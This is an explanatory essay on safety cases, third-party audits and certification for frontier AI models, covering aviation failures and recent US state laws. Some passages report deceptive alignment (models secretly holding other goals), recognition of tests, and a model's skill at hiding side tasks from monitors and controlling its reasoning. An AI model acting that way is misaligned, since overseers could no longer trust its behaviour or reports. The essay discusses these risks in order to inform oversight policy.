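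In Britain, the usual rule is to make the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner keeps reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues recommend this rule partly because ordinary risk calculations fail for human extinction. If the harm counts as infinite, even a tiny chance of it makes the risk infinite. The rule doesn't solve this problem by itself, because no precaution is disproportionate if it prevents an infinite loss. Somebody still has to limit how much a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth.

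To show what they want, the researchers outlined a safety case for a frontier model. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The outline then addresses two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but secretly has others. Each danger has separate branches for development, release and the period after release. This structure is better than a list of test results, but the researchers took the evidence from published studies of various systems, so the outline doesn't show that anyone could complete such a case for one real model. They also concede that many numerical methods from safety engineering will be hard to apply to systems this uncertain.

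Anthropic's August argument on misalignment addresses some of these criticisms. One of its eight claims is about whether the training processes used could have produced hidden misalignment, and others are about how the company would limit harm when its own staff use the models. Another is that the threat modelling is sufficient. GE's researchers could not complete the same step for their runway system, and it is even harder for a model that people can use for almost anything.

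Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection, which Feakins and colleagues discuss. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue for safety may stop looking for signs of danger. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case organises the search for evidence from the start of development. They acknowledge that a bad one produces "paper safety", where the document only confirms what its writers already believed. A 2006 aircraft accident shows how this can happen even in an industry with long experience of safety cases.

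### The loss of a Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight and crashed near Kandahar, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot air duct, a hazard that had been in the design for decades.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which its makers and the Ministry of Defence prepared between 2001 and 2005 and which should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and had missed the key dangers. The people involved treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for more than 30 years was safe.

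BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did much of the analysis. It left more than 40% of the hazards open, meaning nobody had yet shown they were under control, and did not make this clear to its customer. The Ministry had also hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ supported approval of BAE's work without having read the reports.

The Nimrod case is strong evidence that the format can't protect anyone from a careless assessment. If the team had drawn the same beliefs as a neat diagram of claims and evidence, the diagram would have been just as wrong. Nimrod is weaker evidence against safety cases in general, because the method requires a team to look for hazards and deal with them. Abandoning the method would also leave the assumption that the aircraft was safe in place, with no document where someone could challenge it.

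Anthropic's argument contains a milder version of the same assumption. To support its claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, along with evidence from training and testing. That experience is relevant, but Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they do, a good record with smaller models would be weak evidence about the next one.

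### Independent challenge, explicit doubts and upkeep

Defenders of safety cases can answer the Nimrod example with three safeguards, each of which has to be carried out as well as documented. The first is independent challenge. QinetiQ was formally independent, but a reviewer also has to read the evidence, have the skills to dispute it, and report disagreements.

METR (2026) came closer to a certifier's review in March, when it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. METR reviewed the 11 February version and a revised version from 3 March, explained how its two reviews differed, and promised to update its opinion if the public version changed significantly. METR was checking Anthropic's argument itself, which it did not do in its later test of Opus 5.5. But it published the review after the model's release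 and had no power to reverse that release. A certifier would need to see the safety case before release and be able to reject it.

Reviewers also need to know the developer's doubts about its own argument. Anthropic lists the main doubts about its misalignment argument, including that its models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes. Relevant to the second doubt, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

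The Nimrod safety case also recorded doubts, as open hazards, but recording them did not prevent the loss of the aircraft. For each doubt, a safety case should state who must resolve it, by when, and what happens if they don't. For example, a developer that doubts its monitoring would catch a model's hidden actions might require human review of the model's changes to important software until it has better evidence that the monitoring works.

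Upkeep means revising the safety case whenever the system or the evidence changes. The Nimrod team was dealing with an old aircraft whose long service discouraged fresh questions. Anthropic has the opposite problem of rapid change, and released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. At that pace, the easiest way to keep a case up to date is to argue that the new model resembles the last one. Each comparison may be reasonable, but small differences add up. If every model is 10% more capable than its predecessor on some measure, the eighth is almost twice as capable as the first. A certifier should therefore also compare each model with the last one that received a full assessment.

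Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after the incidents, which shows that it will revise a conclusion for the worse, but it kept releasing models. A certifier would have to establish in advance how high the rating could go before the developer must stop releasing them, and who would check that it had stopped.

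## Proposals and laws to audit or approve frontier AI

Frontier developers in the United States mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Researchers and legislators have proposed three ways to involve outsiders. In the first, an auditor checks the company's safety claims and reports the result, but the company still decides whether to release the model. In the second, a company may seek a certifier's approval for its model in return for a legal benefit, such as protection from lawsuits. In the third, the company may not release the model until an authority approves it.

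The designs differ most in what happens after a bad result. An audited company has to explain the result, and may face a penalty if it broke the law. A company that fails to get a certificate loses the benefits of certification but can still sell the model, whereas a company that fails to get a required approval can't sell it. By autumn 2026, Illinois had enacted an audit law, California had considered certification and dropped it, and required approval was still a proposal.

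### What a frontier audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) works out the first design in detail. It proposes that third parties verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices, with secure access to non-public information. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that test products or AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so their employers could gain work from the proposal.

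The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as pursuing the wrong goal; theft of models or user data; and harms that emerge socially, such as addiction to AI. For each kind, the auditor would verify the company's claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate test of one part can lead to a wrong conclusion about the rest. Suppose a developer's public model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but its engineers use an internal version that does help. A test of the public model would miss the risk that an employee, or a thief with an employee's password, misuses the internal one. An auditor of the whole company would ask who can use the internal version and who reviews the logs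 of its use.

Auditors would need more access than evaluators usually get, including to the model's internals, the training process, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company allocates its computing power. The computing records could reveal work the company hadn't mentioned, such as a large training run or a set of tests whose results it left out. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI tool could summarise material too sensitive to share, but the auditor would have to trust the tool.

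A reader can't tell from the word "audit" how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | How much the auditor takes on trust | What the findings can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information comes from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
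| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | A broader judgement of the company's risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again | More confidence across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Very little | A conclusion that the company did not deceive the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

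The levels describe how much confidence a reader can have in the findings, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor, so advertising "AAL-2" without the findings would tell buyers very little. Aviation's levels A to E, by contrast, reflect how bad a failure would be.

Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, so a developer that tried to hide a bad result from its auditor might succeed. This is a serious limit, but hiding the result would be even easier without an auditor.

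Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, a finding that relied on Anthropic's biology safeguards would have lapsed in August, when the company loosened them. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, look again after a release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts of the system automatically.

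### Checking a company against its own framework

A compliance review is narrower. The developer writes a safety framework, and the reviewer checks whether the company followed it.

Suppose one developer promises four weeks of outside testing before each release and delivers three, while another promises "appropriate testing" and spends two days on it. The reviewer would report a deviation only at the first company, although it tested far more thoroughly. This could encourage developers to promise less. A frontier auditor would be more likely to catch the second company, because the auditor would also compare its two days of testing with industry practice.

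Auditors can start compliance reviews before anyone agrees on how safe a frontier model must be, because the criteria already exist. The reviews also make it harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it.

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that California and New York already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but that Illinois was the first state to also require an annual independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

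The audit duty applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), such a developer must publish and follow a framework on catastrophic risks that covers cybersecurity, internal governance and its own use of its models, among other topics. It therefore can't leave a required topic out, although it still has considerable freedom over what to promise. It must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

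*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a related bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists what the audit report must contain. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe and explain material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also set out the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for this work. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can read the report, but the developer has to publish only a high-level summary.

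The lead auditor signs the report, "certifying the results of the audit", but this doesn't certify the company's models. The auditor also doesn't examine each model before release. A developer that released a model every three weeks, as Anthropic did in September, would release about 17 between annual audits.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but none exist for judging whether a developer has properly assessed the risk of a biological attack. The first auditors will have to decide for themselves how much checking is enough, and two careful firms could reach different answers.

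### California's register of auditors and the White House accord

California has started by regulating the auditors. AB 1405, signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. These audits examine the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 does not itself require any company to be audited.

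The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the auditor to describe the limitations of every audit, including anything within its scope that went unassessed and any material gaps in access or evidence. California will thus require the kind of cautions that METR volunteered about its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the auditor has to give the report only to the audited company, so the public may never see these cautions.

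The law also has rules on auditor independence. An auditor may charge reasonable fees but may not assess its own work. It may not assign people to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they had material responsibility at the company for the matter under review. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it.

An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the signed law leaves this out. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company later has a motive to be lenient.

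President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor appointed under it can see only what the company agrees to show, whereas an auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to the necessary records.

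### How California's certificate disappeared

California's SB 813 originally followed the second design, a certificate in return for a legal benefit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, under which the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

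Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies. They said private experts could update standards faster, and developers would have a strong reason to meet those standards. The sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become an MRO and estimated that only a few bodies had the necessary expertise.

In a hypothetical case from the committee's analysis, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not have sued the company or the developer for negligence. The only penalty would have been for the MRO, which could have lost its designation.

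Suppose a precaution costs a developer $2 million and lowers the chance of an accident that would do $100 million of damage from 5% to 2%. It prevents $3 million of damage on average. A developer that has to pay for the damage would therefore save an average of $1 million by taking the precaution, but a developer with a complete defence would lose $2 million, because it pays nothing for the accident either way.

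A good certifier could solve this by requiring the precaution for certification. But it would have to think of every worthwhile precaution in advance, including ones that become possible only after it issues the certificate. Liability gives the developer a reason to look for such precautions itself.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed to weaken the benefit. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), by the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, describes the May 2025 version, in which a certificate created a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. A court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person produced evidence that it had not. If injured people overcame the presumption half the time, the precaution would save the developer only $1.5 million on average, still less than its cost.

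The bill then changed so much that its later versions share little with the first except the number.

| Version | Who would assess | Certificate for AI products? | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private MROs designated by the attorney general | Yes | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The same | Yes | Presumption of reasonable care, which evidence can overcome |
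| January 2026 | "Independent verification organizations" (IVOs) designated by a new state commission | No | None |
| June 2026 | Auditors and IVOs, using minimum and advanced standards from the commission | No | No protection; failing to meet a standard would not by itself create liability |
| Signed, September 2026 | IVOs designated by the Government Operations Agency | No | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

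The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the commission, and the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the rewrite that added it also removed the certificate and the presumption. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have enough expertise to set standards for fields as different as health care and transport. Legislators later removed the commission too.

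The law that the governor signed on 9 September no longer includes certification or protection from liability. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and develop procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI. The agency must also state prominently on its website that publishing the criteria is not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system.

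If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This probably changes little, because courts could already consider whether a company followed good industry standards, according to Consumer Attorneys of California, which made that argument against the first version.

Senator McNerney's office calls the law a voluntary, flexible framework and the first of its kind in the nation. California has created an official list of assessors with demonstrated expertise. The list could help a buyer choose an assessor, but a developer now has much less reason to hire one than it would have had under the original bill. The main benefits to the developer would be customers' trust and some evidence to show a court.

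### Approval before release, step by step

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the third design. The Assembly committee quotes his essay, which compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes rules modelled on the FAA's. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would undergo mandatory third-party testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. If a model failed to meet high safety standards, its release would be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

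Two years earlier, Anthropic had expected the law to eventually require some form of third-party testing, but thought it was not yet obvious which standards would work. Anthropic, which is Amodei's company, would be subject to the new rules, but a large developer can afford approval more easily than a small competitor. The proposal could therefore give Anthropic an advantage, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

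The FAA approves a new aircraft design through a process called type certification, which shows what Amodei's proposal would need at each step.

First, somebody has to decide which products need approval. Amodei's threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows how much computing power it uses, but it may miss a smaller model with dangerous abilities. California's governor raised a similar concern when he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, asking whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks.

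The FAA and the manufacturer then agree on which requirements apply to the design and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. The lack of an equivalent step is the largest gap in the proposal for AI. Amodei names four areas of risk, but a tester would also need to know, for instance, how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Without such limits, an authority could block one model and approve another with similar results, and neither company could predict the decision.

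Aircraft manufacturers carry out many of the certification tests themselves, and the FAA or people acting for it check the work. Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test AI models, which would be more independent. A policy framework that Anthropic published with his essay adds that evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer, see its unredacted risk report, and be mostly free to publish their concerns. The framework suggests government funding or a common pool of money to keep evaluators independent.

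The developer then has to wait while the authority decides. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a US order of June 2026 asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, and that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The order concerns access, but it suggests how much delay is politically acceptable. The UK Institute's deepest tests of a single ability take several weeks, so a month would leave little time to cover four areas, fix a problem and test again.

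A manufacturer also needs approval to produce the aircraft, and each aircraft must match the certified design. Copies of an AI model are identical, but the developer may run them with different instructions, tools and safeguards. An inspector would have to confirm that customers receive the combination the authority approved.

After certification, the FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of a type or ground them all. An authority could similarly order a developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own servers. But it couldn't recall a model if anyone can download and copy its weights, the numbers that make it work. For those models, the authority would have to get the decision right before release. A rule that applies only at release wouldn't cover earlier use by the developer's own staff.

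The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a federal discussion draft, falls between an audit and an approval system. It proposes a federal centre that would license IVOs. According to the Assembly committee, a large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to check its compliance and judge whether its framework is adequate. An IVO could therefore fault the company that promised only "appropriate testing", even if the company kept that promise. The centre could refer a case to the attorney general, but developers wouldn't need its approval before each release.

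### The case for certification

Buyers usually can't check the safety of an AI system themselves. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality.

Suppose half the chatbots sold to hospitals are reliable. A hospital would pay $100,000 a year for a reliable one and $40,000 for an unreliable one. If it can't tell them apart, it will pay about $70,000 for either. But a reliable chatbot costs $80,000 a year to provide, so the makers of reliable chatbots lose money and leave the market.

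Now add a certifier that passes every reliable chatbot and mistakenly passes a share q of the unreliable ones. A certified chatbot is worth, in thousands of dollars,

(100 + 40q) / (1 + q)

An imperfect certificate can still be useful. If the certifier passes 30% of the unreliable products, the value is about $86,000, which is enough to keep the reliable makers in business. If it passes half of the unreliable products (q = 0.5), the value falls to $80,000. A certifier that passes more than half no longer keeps the reliable makers in business.

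A developer could publish its own test results instead, but it has a conflict of interest. It loses money if it delays a release, while other people may suffer most of the harm if it releases too early. Even honest staff can skew the results by choosing the more convenient of two reasonable tests, or by no longer looking for faults once they have a good result.

Requirements can also lead to better tests. IDx planned its eye-disease trial around what the FDA wanted, and the trial showed that an earlier laboratory figure was too optimistic. A frontier developer has no comparable duty to find out whether its safeguards work as well against determined attackers as in its own tests.

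### Immature standards, open-ended uses and changing models

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations argued in a letter quoted by the Assembly committee that the AI auditing ecosystem is "virtually non-existent". It lacks standard procedures, rules of conduct for auditors and enough people for complex audits. If legislators require certificates now, certifiers may have to rely on whatever is easy to measure, and developers will then design their models to pass.

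Standards and auditors rarely appear until somebody needs them. Certifiers could begin with narrow requirements that they can already test, such as whether a developer secures its models against theft, and add others as the science improves. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend AAL-1, which is already feasible, as the baseline. This approach works for security and record-keeping but less well for catastrophic risk, because passing several easy requirements doesn't show that a model meets the hard one that nobody can yet test.

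The Senate committee's analysis also objects to certificates that give immunity on the grounds that nobody can foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Defenders can reply that a certificate doesn't have to cover every use. A certifier could confirm only that a model's safeguards withstood a stated kind of attack, or could assess a product built on the model for one purpose, such as summarising medical records. The reply is sound, but while a hospital could use the certificate for the medical records product, the public still wouldn't know whether the model as a whole is safe.

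Frontier models also change faster than certifiers can assess them. Certificates could lapse when the developer makes a change outside agreed limits, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audit findings. An authority could also approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does with change control plans. But both methods require someone to predict which changes matter, and it is hard to predict which kinds of further training will leave a frontier model's dangerous abilities unchanged.

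### Certifiers who depend on the companies they certify

When certifiers compete for clients, they have a reason to lower their standards, as the Senate committee warned about SB 813. Even honest competition can cause trouble. Suppose each certifier mistakenly passes an unreliable chatbot 10% of the time and a maker may keep trying until one of them says yes. If their mistakes are independent, a maker that can approach n certifiers gets a certificate with probability

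1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 41% with five certifiers and 52% with seven. The higher figure is enough to drive the reliable makers out of the hospital market, even though no certifier has become less careful.

Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urge exploring ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. California will forbid IVOs to accept fees that depend on the result. This prevents the most direct conflict of interest, but an IVO may still worry that a client it fails won't hire it again.

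The Boeing 737 MAX is a hard test of certification because aviation has mature standards and a regulator with strong legal powers. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when it calculated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials did not know this. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about MCAS. The group was responsible for pilot training requirements.

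The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who act on the agency's behalf. The US House transportation committee, which investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, concluded in 2020 that this arrangement created conflicts of interest and had weakened the FAA's oversight. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

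This strongly supports the objection to certifiers who depend on the maker. But independence alone might not have prevented the crashes, because even an independent expert can't assess a change they don't know about. A certifier of frontier models would therefore need direct access to the developer's records, and the developer would have to be legally required to report important changes.

Boeing had also certified the MAX as a modified version of an aircraft from the 1960s, so reviewers concentrated on what was new. A frontier developer that justifies each model by its similarity to the last one risks the same mistake, because a seemingly small difference can matter a great deal when it affects how the system fails.

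Authorities around the world later grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and made other corrections. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification to manufacturers. A private auditor could have published a critical report, but it couldn't have stopped the flights. The case is a good argument against letting AI developers' own staff certify their models, but it gives little support for doing without a certifying authority.

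### False comfort

Even a sound certificate can make people less safe if it leads them to stop checking for themselves. Suppose a bank's own tests find 60% of the serious faults in the AI systems it buys, and a certifier's assessment finds 50%. If the two find faults independently, together they catch 80%. But if the bank drops its own tests because a product has a certificate, only the certifier's 50% are caught, which is fewer than the bank found alone.

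Defenders of certification can reply that buyers are already reassured by weaker evidence, such as a system card or a news report that a government has tested the model. A certificate at least has a stated scope, and the certifier can withdraw it. This is a good argument where the alternative is no check at all, but it doesn't apply to the bank, which was already doing a better check of its own. A law that introduced certificates could address this by requiring banks, hospitals and other high-risk users to keep testing the products they buy in the setting where they use them.
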